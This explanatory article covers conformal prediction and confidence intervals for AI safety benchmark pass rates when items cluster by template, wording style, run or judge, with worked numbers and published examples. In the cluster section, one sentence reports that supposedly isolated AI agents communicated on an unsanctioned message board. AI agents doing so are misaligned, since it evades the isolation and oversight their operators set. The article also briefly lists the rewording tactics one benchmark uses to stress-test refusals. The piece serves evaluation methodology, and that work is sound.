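# Conformal prediction and confidence bounds on AI safety benchmark pass rates when test items are dependent

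## Pass rates, two kinds of interval, and exchangeable items

A safety benchmark for an AI model is a fixed set of test prompts or tasks, with a rule for deciding whether the model behaved safely on each one. An item is one prompt or task together with its graded result. The pass rate is the share of items on which the model behaved safely, and the failure rate is one minus the pass rate. Developers publish these rates and use them to compare models. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 responded badly to harmful single-message requests "somewhat more often" than the company's other recent models. A difference like that might not hold on another set of prompts, so readers want an interval around the rate that reflects how much it varies between sets.

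Conformal prediction is a family of methods for building ranges of this general kind. It ranks a new item's score among the scores of past items. It is distribution-free, meaning it works whatever the distribution of the data, but it still assumes something about how the items relate to one another. The range it produces is for the new item's score, not for a pass rate.

### A benchmark of 1,000 prompts

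A hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 prompts, made by writing 20 wordings of each of 50 templates. Each template is a scenario with gaps to fill. A model passes 960 of the prompts, so its pass rate is 96%.

The 40 failures can be spread across many templates or concentrated in a few. In the "spread" arrangement, the model fails one wording of each of 40 templates and none of the other 10. In the "concentrated" arrangement, it fails all 20 wordings of two templates and none of the other 48. The pass rate is 96% in both cases, but the concentrated model cannot handle two scenarios at all, and nobody knows how many more such scenarios exist outside the benchmark.

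### A range for a rate and a range for the next result

A confidence interval is a range, computed from data, that is meant to contain a fixed unknown quantity, such as a pass rate, in a stated share of repetitions. The stated share, usually 95%, is the nominal coverage, and the share actually achieved is the coverage. The textbook 95% formula takes the observed pass rate p on n items and adds and subtracts a margin of 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For the benchmark, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04/1,000), or about 1.2 percentage points, so the interval runs from 94.8% to 97.2%.

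The formula uses only the totals, so it gives both arrangements the same interval, which is much too narrow for the concentrated one. Suppose that 4% of all the templates the makers might have written are bad, meaning the model always fails on them, and that it always passes on the rest. The true pass rate across templates is then 96%. A fresh draw of 50 templates contains exactly two bad ones only 28% of the time. The observed rate is 98% with one bad template and 94% with three, and every count other than two gives an interval that misses 96%. The nominal 95% interval therefore covers the true rate only 28% of the time. The 20 wordings of a template form a cluster, a group of items with a common origin whose results tend to agree. Statisticians measure the effect of clustering with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the observed pass rate.

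A prediction interval instead aims to contain one future outcome. When the outcomes are categories, such as pass and fail, the range is called a prediction set. For example, after 100 flips of a fair coin, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of heads extends about 10 percentage points to either side of the observed share. After 10,000 flips it extends about 1 point, and it keeps shrinking with more flips. The 95% prediction set for the next flip is {heads, tails} in both cases, because neither side alone comes up 95% of the time. For a coin that lands heads 96% of the time, the 95% prediction set is {heads} and the 99% set is {heads, tails}. Both sets contain outcomes rather than probabilities, so neither gives an estimate of the 96% chance of heads, however many flips are observed.

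Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, trace the prediction interval to a rule that R. A. Fisher gave in 1935 and the confidence interval to Jerzy Neyman in 1937. They illustrate Fisher's rule with counts that Emanuel Czuber's students collected in 1900. The students drew balls with replacement from an urn of six and counted how often ball number 1 came up in each batch of 100 draws. The first 19 counts average 16.53. Fisher's rule predicts that the twentieth will lie between 10 and 23, and it was 16. A 95% confidence interval for the long-run average, computed from the same 19 counts, runs from about 14.9 to 18.1. More batches would narrow the confidence interval around the true average of 16.67, but they would barely narrow the prediction interval, because individual batches would still vary as much as before.

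With either kind of interval, the 95% describes the procedure before the data come in. Shafer and Vovk illustrate this with a case that has only two possible labels. A valid 95% procedure will sometimes return both labels, a set that must contain the true one, and it may also return neither, a set that must be wrong. Once someone has seen either set, 95% is no longer a reasonable probability that it contains the true label.

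### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is the most widely used conformal method. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes it for items with features x, such as the prompt, and an outcome y, such as pass or fail or a numerical harm rating.

1. Choose a score function s(x, y) that gives a large value when the outcome y looks unusual for features x. Fit it on separate data, not on the items in step 2.
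2. Take n calibration items, whose results are already known, and compute the score of each.
3. Choose an error level α, such as 0.05. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and find position k, which is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. The score at that position is the threshold. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite.
4. For a new item with features x, the prediction set contains every outcome y for which s(x, y) is at or below the threshold.

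With a numerical outcome, a common score is the distance between the outcome and a model's forecast, and the set is then an interval around that forecast. For pass and fail, a crude score is 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure, whatever the prompt. With the 1,000 benchmark items as calibration items and α set to 0.05, (1 − α)(n + 1) is 0.95 × 1,001 = 950.95, so k is 951. The sorted list holds 960 zeros followed by 40 ones, so the 951st score is 0 and the prediction set is {pass}. With α at 0.01, k is 991, the 991st score is 1, and the set is {pass, fail}. The spread and concentrated arrangements give identical answers because sorting the scores discards the information about which template each item came from.

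At 95% coverage, the method needs at least 19 calibration items. With 18, k is 19, which exceeds the number of items, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every outcome.

A short proof shows that the set covers the new outcome at least 95% of the time. Suppose for now that the n calibration scores and the new item's true score are all different. If every ordering of these n + 1 scores is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is k or lower, which has probability k/(n + 1). Because k is at least (1 − α)(n + 1), this probability is at least 1 − α.

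Rounding up barely raises coverage above 95%. With 1,000 calibration items, the coverage is 951/1,001, or 95.005%. Ties can only raise it further, and nearly all items tie when scores are 0 or 1. The coverage guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score function, though a poor score function makes the sets large and uninformative.

The proof guarantees coverage on average over draws of the calibration items and the new item together, but an analyst has only one calibration set. A procedure would satisfy a 95% guarantee even if it covered every future item after 19 out of 20 calibration draws and no future item after the twentieth. Coverage cannot vary this much when items are drawn independently from a single distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, in that case, its standard deviation across calibration sets is about √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2))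 if the scores have no ties. For α = 0.05 and 1,000 calibration items, that is 0.7 percentage points. They also warn that the rank proof's weaker assumption, that all orderings of the items are equally likely, does not limit the variation in this way.

Coverage is also averaged over new items. Overall coverage of 95% could mean 99% on four-fifths of the prompts and 79% on the rest, which could be the prompts that matter most.

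### Exchangeable is weaker than independent

The rank proof requires only that all orderings of the scores be equally likely. This property is called exchangeability. Items are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable items can also be dependent, so that learning one result changes the odds on the others.

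An example from Shafer and Vovk shows how exchangeability differs from independence. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and another lands heads 10% of the time. Somebody picks one of them at random, without saying which, and flips it twice. The probability of two heads is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, and two tails have the same probability. Heads then tails and tails then heads each have probability 0.09. Reversing the order of the flips doesn't change the probability of any outcome, so the flips are exchangeable. But they are far from independent, because the second flip comes up heads half the time overall and 82% of the time after a first head.

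Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that every infinite exchangeable sequence of binary results is equivalent to drawing a coin's weight from some distribution and then flipping that coin repeatedly, as *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009) describes it. As Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau explain in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023), the running share of successes then converges to a random value, the weight of the coin that was drawn.

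A template is a coin of this kind. Suppose an analyst draws one at random from the supply in which 4% are bad, and writes many wordings of it. If the wordings come in no particular order, their results are exchangeable, and the first one passes with probability 96%. But as the analyst adds wordings, the running pass rate tends to 100% if the template is good and to 0% if it is bad. If the template is good and all of 1,000 wordings pass, the 95% lower confidence bound is 99.7%. That bound is valid for this template but too high for the pass rate across templates, which is 96%. To estimate the rate across templates, the analyst needs more templates, because more wordings of the same one would only move the bound closer to 100%.

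De Finetti's theorem requires a sequence that could go on forever, and it can fail for short sequences. Wagenmakers and colleagues use the example of an urn with one red and one black ball. If the first ball drawn is red, the second must be black. The two draws are exchangeable, but no hidden coin could produce them, because a hidden coin can make results agree more often than chance would, but never less often. The spread arrangement is somewhat like the urn, because each of the 40 templates that fail has exactly one failing wording, so after one failure the other 19 wordings are certain to pass. Its failures are more evenly spread than chance would make them. Among 1,000 independent items with a 96% pass rate, about 22 of the 50 templates would have no failures, compared with 10 in the spread arrangement.

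The exception matters less as the possible sequence gets longer. Wagenmakers and colleagues quote a bound that Diaconis and Freedman proved in 1980. If k results are the start of an exchangeable sequence of length n, their distribution is within 4k/n of some mixture of independent coin-flip sequences in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For 20 wordings out of a possible 2,000, the bound is 0.04.

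Exchangeable wordings within each template do not make the whole benchmark exchangeable. Suppose the concentrated arrangement is listed template by template, with the templates in random order. If item 1 fails, item 2 also fails because it is another wording of the same template, but item 21, from the next template, fails with probability 1/49, or about 2%. Swapping items 2 and 21 therefore changes the joint distribution. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, make the same point about children sampled from several classrooms. The classrooms may be exchangeable with each other, and so may the children within a room, but results from the same room can be correlated. Split conformal prediction on the pooled children then has no guarantee for a child from a new classroom, so they developed a version for clusters.

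The guarantee also depends on where the new item comes from. *Formal construction of some exchangeable structures* (2023) notes that choosing positions at random from any list yields an exchangeable sequence. An analyst can therefore set aside one of the 1,000 items at random, calibrate on the other 999, and keep the guarantee in either arrangement. The prediction set is {pass}, and it is right 96% of the time. This argument does not cover an item from a fifty-first template, because that item was not chosen at random from the same list as the others.

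Anyone who wants to know how the model would do on scenarios outside the benchmark needs to consider the fifty-first template. The textbook confidence interval gives a range for a rate, but it treats the 1,000 items as independent. Split conformal prediction doesn't require independence, but it predicts the next result instead of a rate. Which of these methods, with or without changes, can bound a pass rate when the items are dependent?

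## Choosing the target pass rate and finding the clusters

A reported pass rate of 96% can refer to at least four different quantities, and the same 1,000 results give a different interval depending on which one it is meant to contain.

### Four target rates

The fixed-items rate is the model's pass rate on exactly these 1,000 items. Because the items stay the same across repetitions, only the model's answers vary, and most models generate those partly at random. If the model always gave the same answers and the grader always gave the same grades, the rate would be 96% with no uncertainty. Otherwise, an interval requires the answers to be independent draws from the same model at the same settings.

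The new-wordings rate covers every wording the makers might have written for the same 50 templates. The wordings now vary along with the answers, while the templates stay fixed. The interval requires the 20 wordings of each template to be a random sample of its possible wordings, or at least exchangeable with the ones the makers did not write.

The new-templates rate covers scenarios the makers could have written but didn't. Templates, wordings and answers all vary, and the interval requires the 50 templates to be independent draws from the same supply as any future ones. Benchmark makers almost never draw templates at random from a list, so this is an assumption about how they come up with scenarios. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explicitly makes the same assumption, describing the supply of questions as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen".

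The real-use rate is the share of actual users' requests that the model handles safely. These requests come from a different source than the benchmark items, so an interval for this rate needs a stated link between the two, such as known weights for reweighting the items. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example without such a link, in which a model always fails on a kind of request that makes up almost none of the benchmark and almost all of real use. The benchmark will probably record no failures, while the real failure rate is close to 100%.

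Kaur also compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of text similarity, benchmark prompts average 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how close the benchmarks are to what attackers type. Some benchmark makers now warn about the gap between benchmarks and real use. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests models that defend people against AI-written scams, has 20 families of scenarios and cautions that its intervals are not "population-level deployment guarantees".

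A developer who wants to know whether an update broke anything on an existing test suite can use the fixed-items rate. Most safety claims extend beyond the items in one suite. For example, a claim that a model refuses to help with fraud is about fraud scenarios in general, so supporting it requires at least the new-templates rate.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), a report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues on part of this distinction. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science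 questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a mix of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages).

NIST's web summary, *New Report*, compares the widths of 95% intervals from three methods on GPQA-Diamond. The "simple average" method divides the standard deviation of the results by √n. The "regression-free" method also takes an average but runs each question several times and accounts for the repeats. The generalized linear mixed model is a regression that gives each question its own difficulty.

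For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gives unnecessarily wide intervals, much wider than those from the regression-free method. For generalized accuracy, the simple average's intervals are valid but still the widest of the three methods. The regression-free method gives narrower intervals, and the mixed model gives the narrowest but requires extra assumptions. Intervals are wider overall for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

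Miller's breakdown of the variance explains why. Suppose each question has its own probability of a pass. Let V be the variance of these probabilities across questions, and W the average variance of the model's answers to a single question. With n independent questions and one answer to each, the variance of the observed rate is (V + W)/n. Benchmark accuracy holds the questions fixed, so only W/n matters, but the variance formula for the simple average also includes V. In Miller's example, the probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6, and holding the questions fixed removes a third of the variance. Asking each question K times replaces W with W/K. As K grows, the interval for benchmark accuracy shrinks toward zero width, while the variance used for the generalized accuracy interval can't fall below V/n.

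Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show how the same score can come from different mixes of V and W. According to NIST, a set of models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies". On the penguin task, the models answered each question more consistently, but their performance varied more between questions.

NIST's two kinds of accuracy are enough for a benchmark like GPQA-Diamond, whose questions experts wrote one at a time. They aren't specific enough for a benchmark made from templates, because an item "similar" to the existing ones could be a new wording of an existing scenario or a new scenario. Choosing between these two meanings of "similar" can matter more than choosing between NIST's two kinds of accuracy.

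### How safety benchmarks are built

Thinking up a realistic harmful scenario takes much longer than rewording one, so many safety benchmarks contain far more items than scenarios. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) has ten harmful tasks for AI agents in each of 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment. Each task comes in four versions, with full instructions or with some details missing, and with or without a hint about which tool to use first. Researchers who reuse the tasks also reuse this structure, so the 176 AgentHarm cases that *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) adapts come from 44 scenarios.

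*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains ten unsafe requests in each of 44 categories and rewrites every request in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, appeals to logic, simple ciphers and translations into languages such as Tamil. *BBQ* (2021), a test of social bias in question answering, has 58,492 items generated by filling the slots in hand-written templates. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), its Spanish and Catalan adaptations, use the same approach.

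Newer benchmarks also follow the pattern. *BioDisclose* (2026), which covers dangerous biomedical information, has 20 prompts for each of its core scenarios and is the closest real match to the benchmark of 50 templates. *AURA-Eval* (2026) derives its items from recorded sequences of agent actions, and *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) builds attacks on top of a smaller set of ordinary tasks.

| Benchmark | Items | Separate origins | Items per origin |
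|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, from Andriushchenko and colleagues | 440 | 110 tasks | 4 |
| SORRY-Bench, from Xie and colleagues | 9,240 | 440 requests | 21 |
| *BioDisclose* | 480 | 24 scenarios | 20 |
| *AURA-Eval* | 1,249 | 152 action sequences | about 8 |
| *SkillSafetyBench* | 155 | 47 tasks | about 3 |
| *EsBBQ and CaBBQ*, age items | 4,068 | 23 templates | about 177 |

### Finding the clusters

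The best evidence of clustering is the record of how the makers generated the items, such as template numbers, seed files or the script that filled the slots. An analyst should trace these records back to the original source material, because different templates can share a source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, encountered this problem with GSM-Symbolic, a maths benchmark whose 250 templates come from only 100 original questions. Qiu first divided the templates into two supposedly separate groups within each difficulty level. In 20 such splits, between 28 and 37 of the original questions ended up in both groups.

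Records can also suggest several groupings. *SameFact* (2026), which tests how agents respond to safety facts, has 300 pairs of items that fall into 43 template families, 51 combinations of template family and context, or 39 scenario blocks. For the new-templates rate, the right cluster is the largest unit that the makers would have to invent for a new edition. If that unit is unclear, it is safer to try each grouping and report the widest interval.

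Groupings that would stay the same in a new edition are not clusters in this sense. A new edition of AgentHarm would presumably keep its 11 categories with ten tasks each, so differences between fraud and harassment wouldn't make the overall rate vary between editions. Qiu tested this on MATH-500, whose 500 maths problems fall into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Ordinary 95% intervals covered the true score only 58% of the time when each simulated benchmark took all its problems from 12 of the 35 combinations, but 99% of the time when every simulated benchmark had the same mix of combinations.

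Wording styles can form clusters that cut across templates. Suppose the benchmark's makers used the same 20 styles for every template, as Xie and colleagues did, and all 40 failures in the spread arrangement are misspelled versions. An analyst who groups items only by template would see evenly spread failures and miss that the model fails 80% of misspelled prompts and passes all the others.

When the records are missing, an analyst can use text similarity instead. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts are near-identical at a similarity threshold of 0.95. In *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure redundancy by comparing vector representations of the items' text and by checking whether two items' results rise and fall together across many models. They discard redundant items to reduce computation, but an analyst could use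 the same measures to cluster similar items. Text comparison can miss prompts that describe the same scenario in very different words, and unrelated items can have correlated results simply because both are hard for weak models.

Repeated answers to one prompt also form a cluster. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, has 225 short scenarios and 6,750 runs. Because a model's answers to one scenario barely change between runs, counting each run as a separate item would make the standard error about 5.5 times too small. (The standard error is the standard deviation of the observed rate over repetitions, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large.)

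Sampling several answers per prompt can make it unclear which pass rate is being measured, as well as how large the sample is. Kaur points to the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reports four flagged prompts out of 328. If the prompts are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the flagged share is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, and the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Users receive answers one at a time, so the failure rate per answer matters to them, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

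Finally, items can share an environment. AgentHarm's tasks use a common pool of 104 simulated tools. If the simulated email tool had a bug, all the tasks that send email could fail together, whatever their category. Separate runs can also be dependent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

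### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, r, is the correlation between the results of two items from the same cluster. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it equivalently as the share of total variance that lies between clusters. A model with a 96% pass rate fails a randomly chosen item 4% of the time. If r is 0.3 and the model has failed one wording of a template, it fails another wording of that template about 33% of the time (4% + 0.3 × 96%).

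The design effect follows from adding up variances. Suppose every cluster has m items and each result has variance v. The variance of the cluster's total is the sum of m variances, each equal to v, and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to rv. That comes to mv × (1 + (m − 1)r). Independent items would give mv, so clustering multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)r.

Leslie Kish set out this formula for surveys in 1965. With 20 wordings per template and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. Dividing the 1,000 items by the design effect gives an effective sample size of about 149, the number of independent items that would be equally informative. The standard error grows by a factor of √6.7, from 0.62 to 1.60 percentage points, and the 95% interval widens from 94.8–97.2% to 92.9–99.1%.

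Writing more wordings per template would barely increase the effective sample size. With 40 per template, the benchmark would have 2,000 items, equivalent to about 157 independent ones, and the effective size could not exceed 50/0.3, or about 167, however many wordings were added. Writing 50 more templates with 20 wordings each would double the effective size to about 299.

When clusters differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* recommends using the average size for m as a reasonable approximation, but it can be a poor one if the sizes differ a lot. Suppose ten templates have 60 wordings each and 40 templates have ten each. The average is still 20, but most items are in the large clusters. The exact calculation replaces m with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the number of items, which is 40 here. With r = 0.3, the design effect is then 12.7 rather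 than 6.7.

The usual estimate of r for equal-sized clusters is (B − W)/(B + (m − 1)W), where B is m times the variance of the cluster pass rates and W is the average variance of the results within clusters. In the concentrated arrangement, all 20 wordings of each template have the same result, so W is 0 and r is 1. The design effect is therefore 20, and the 1,000 items count as 50. In the spread arrangement, B is about 0.008 and W is 0.04, so the estimate of r is about −0.04.

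Published values of r cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 1:

- *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Averaged over 30 models, r is 0.90 and the design effect is about 40. At a 75% score, the 95% margin rises from 1.2 to 7.5 points, so the benchmark can't separate three leading models.
- Qiu estimated r at 0.74 for variants of one GSM-Symbolic template, and at only 0.037 for programming tasks from the same code repository in SWE-bench Verified.
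- *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents for capability and safety, found an r of 0.48 between repeated trials of one task in a pilot.
- *Who Gets Named* (2026), on which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Its r of 0.258 gives a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers count as 407.

Small correlations can matter when clusters are very large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro by its 14 subjects, with about 859 items each, and looks at the differences between pairs of models. The median r is 0.001, but the median design effect is 1.88, and for one pair of models the design effect reaches 31.5. The subjects may not be appropriate clusters, though, since a new edition of the benchmark might well keep the same 14.

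In some datasets, clustering makes no practical difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. People rarely reuse a prompt there, and allowing for correlation within prompts left the standard errors almost unchanged. None of the values above comes from reworded harmful requests, so someone analysing a refusal benchmark should estimate r from that benchmark's results.

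### Clustered standard errors

Miller, who works at Anthropic, brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences to the evaluation of language models in 2024. They require independent clusters, but they don't need equal cluster sizes or a separate estimate of r. Let s be the result of an item, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let s̄ be the overall pass rate. Miller's formula is

SE = √( SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ),

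where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster. Pairs that agree push the standard error up, and pairs that disagree generally pull it down. An easier way to compute the same thing is to add up s − s̄ within each cluster, square each cluster's total, add the squares, divide by n² and take the square root.

In the concentrated arrangement, each wording of a bad template contributes 0 − 0.96, so the template's total is −19.2 and its square is 368.64. Each good template totals 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, with a square of 0.64. The squares for the two bad templates and 48 good ones add up to 768. Dividing by 1,000² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.77 percentage points, compared with 0.62 from the ordinary formula. The 95% margin is then 5.4 points, which puts the upper end of the interval above 100%. Clustered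 standard errors also tend to be too small when there are few clusters.

On real data from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, 1.10 times on RACE-H and 1.88 times on MGSM. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM translates each maths question into several languages. Squaring the ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 1.2 and 3.5. The design effect is much larger for DROP than for RACE-H partly because DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has only three or four. If all clusters in a test were the same size, the ratios would imply an r of about 0.54 for DROP, 0.09 for RACE-H and 0.28 for MGSM.

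For the spread arrangement, the formula gives a clustered standard error of 0.28 points, less than half the ordinary one, because the failures are so evenly spread. An analyst shouldn't trust that figure for new templates. With randomly drawn templates the true r can't be negative, so the low figure is either luck or a sign of some other structure. The misspelling example has such a structure. Grouping those same results by style instead of by template gives a standard error of 3.90 points, which is the relevant figure if a new edition would use new styles.

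The standard errors for the four targets, in percentage points and with templates as the clusters, are:

| Target | Spread | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-items rate | 0 to 0.62 | 0 to 0.62 |
| New-wordings rate | 0.62 | 0 |
| New-templates rate | 0.28 by the formula; 0.62 is safer | 2.77 |
| Real-use rate | unknown | unknown |

The first row is a range because one answer per item isn't enough to estimate how random the answers are. The figures for new wordings come from the variance within each template, with the 50 templates held fixed. For this target, the concentrated arrangement looks more precise because every wording of a template gives the same result. Its zero is only an estimate, however, since a template that failed on 14% of its possible wordings would still pass 20 in a row about 5% of the time.

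### How evaluators have used clustering since 2024

Several safety benchmarks now compute intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which serves much the same purpose as Miller's formula. The analyst draws clusters at random with replacement, keeps every item in each, recomputes the pass rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the recomputed rates. *BioDisclose* resamples its 24 scenarios this way, and its interval for a 12.3-point gap between a Claude model and a GPT model runs from 2.9 to 21.0 points. *AURA-Eval* resamples its original action sequences, and *ClawsBench* resamples tasks. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) packages the method in a free software library that reads the output of common evaluation tools.

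*DiscernBench* (2026), which tests models on each scenario under four kinds of pressure, resamples scenarios too. It warns that its intervals leave out the randomness of the model's answers, because each model had only one run. This warning is mostly unnecessary for the new-templates rate, because the observed differences between scenarios already include this randomness (the W in Miller's breakdown). However, a single run isn't enough to separate V from W or to detect anything that affected the whole run.

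Qiu ran the most direct test of how much clustering affects coverage. Each simulated benchmark had 100 GSM-Symbolic problems, drawn from 100, 50, 20 or 10 templates. As the number of templates fell, the standard deviation of the score rose from 2.65 to 9.24 points. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about 13.5 points wide, so its coverage dropped from 99% to 92%, 69% and 51%. Qiu then multiplied the interval widths by the square root of the design effect, using an r estimated from separate questions, and coverage on the clustered benchmarks returned to between 93% and 98%. The test used one small maths model, so the exact figures may not carry over to refusals, but the ordinary formula ignores templates there too.

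Developers' reports have been slower to change. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier AI developers and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total. None of the documents gave enough information about dependence to calculate a design effect.

### When every item has the same judge

In many safety benchmarks, another language model, the judge, labels each answer safe or unsafe. Because every item shares this judge, the whole benchmark is one cluster with respect to the judge's errors. If the judge passes borderline answers it should fail, it will do so in all 50 templates, and comparing templates won't reveal the error.

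*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured this effect on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Three judge models graded 141 answers from four chatbots. Differences between the judges' average grades accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety rate, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Across this test and one on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included such sources of error. Adding more items would not have reduced the differences between the judges' averages.

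Asking one judge repeatedly doesn't help much either. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025), seven models each judged ten times whether the same answers to reasoning questions matched reference answers. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation r between one judge's ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten ratings therefore carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. As the number of ratings grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so even unlimited ratings from one of these judges would be worth no more than two independent ones. Zhang and Martinez have since revised the paper with newer models.

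The judges in that study checked reasoning rather than safety, but a safety judge that misreads a prompt is also likely to misread it the next time. Using different judges works better than asking the same one again. Messing projected that grading the 141 AILuminate answers with three judges and three versions of the grading prompt would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of using one of each. This still wouldn't correct a mistake that all three judges share, and finding one would take human labels.

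## What a conformal guarantee says about a pass rate

Suppose for now that the benchmark's 1,000 items are drawn independently from one source, with no shared templates, and that the model still passes 960 of them. This is the easiest case for any interval method, but split conformal prediction still gives no interval for the pass rate. Researchers have tried to derive one from it in two ways, by reading a level off the data and by using a stricter form of the guarantee.

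### Prediction sets for pass and fail

With scores of 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure, the method can return only {pass} or {pass, fail}. If the score also depended on the prompt, the method could also return {fail} or an empty set.

The set is {pass} when the number of passes is at least (1 − α)(n + 1). At the 95% level with 1,000 items, every model with 951 or more passes gets this set, and all models with 950 or fewer share a different one.

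The set {pass} covers the next result with probability p, the true pass rate, and {pass, fail} always covers it. Suppose p is 95% and the analyst has 500 items. At the 95% level, the set is {pass} only if at least 476 items pass, which happens in 47% of repetitions. In the other 53%, the set is {pass, fail}, so average coverage is 0.47 × 95% + 0.53 × 100%, or about 97.6%. For a worse model, with a true rate of 93%, the set is {pass} only about 3% of the time, and average coverage is 99.8%. The guarantee holds for both models, but coverage goes up as the model gets worse, so it can't serve as an estimate of the pass rate.

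### Mouzouni's reliability level

An analyst could instead run the method at every level and report the highest level that still gives {pass}. That level is the number of passes divided by n + 1, which for the benchmark is 960/1,001, or 95.9%. It looks like a pass rate with a small safety correction, and it seems to come with a conformal guarantee.

Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, calls this number the "reliability level" and proposes it as a test that a system must pass before deployment. The method asks a model each question ten times, merges answers that mean the same thing and ranks them by frequency. The question's score is the rank of the correct answer, so a score of 1 means the most frequent answer was right. The reliability level is the number of calibration questions with a score of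 1, divided by n + 1. According to Mouzouni, a person needs to check only 50 to 100 answers to compute it.

Mouzouni tested GPT-4.1 on five benchmarks and four other models on two or three of them. The levels range from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on the exam benchmark MMLU to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. For each benchmark, Mouzouni used one group of questions for calibration and another for testing. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 and a standard 95% lower limit computed from the same calibration counts.

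| Benchmark | Calibration passes | Reliability level | 95% lower limit | Accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 474 of 500 | 94.6% | 92.9% | 95.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 418 of 500 | 83.4% | 80.6% | 79.8% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 396 of 408 | 96.8% | 95.3% | 97.6% |
| BigBench (film recommendations) | 95 of 125 | 75.4% | 68.9% | 76.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58 of 82 | 69.9% | 61.4% | 64.6% |

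Mouzouni describes the reliability level as a lower bound on how often the most frequent answer will be right in later use, and says the two differ by at most 1/(n + 1), which is 0.2 percentage points for 500 questions. But the test accuracy was below this bound on MMLU and HumanEval, and the gap was larger than 1/(n + 1) on all five benchmarks. The test questions are a sample too, so these results don't prove that the true accuracy was below the bound. On MMLU, for example, the 95% interval for the test accuracy runs from 76% to 83%. This uncertainty also explains how the test accuracy there could fall slightly below the standard lower limit.

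The claim is true on average. If the items are independent, the expected number of passes is np, so the expected reliability level is np/(n + 1). With 500 items and a true rate of 95%, this is 94.8%, just below the true rate. In a single study, though, the number of passes typically varies by about five either way. The reliability level exceeds the true rate whenever the model passes 476 or more items, which happens in 47% of repeated studies. A 95% lower bound should exceed the true rate in at most 5% of them.

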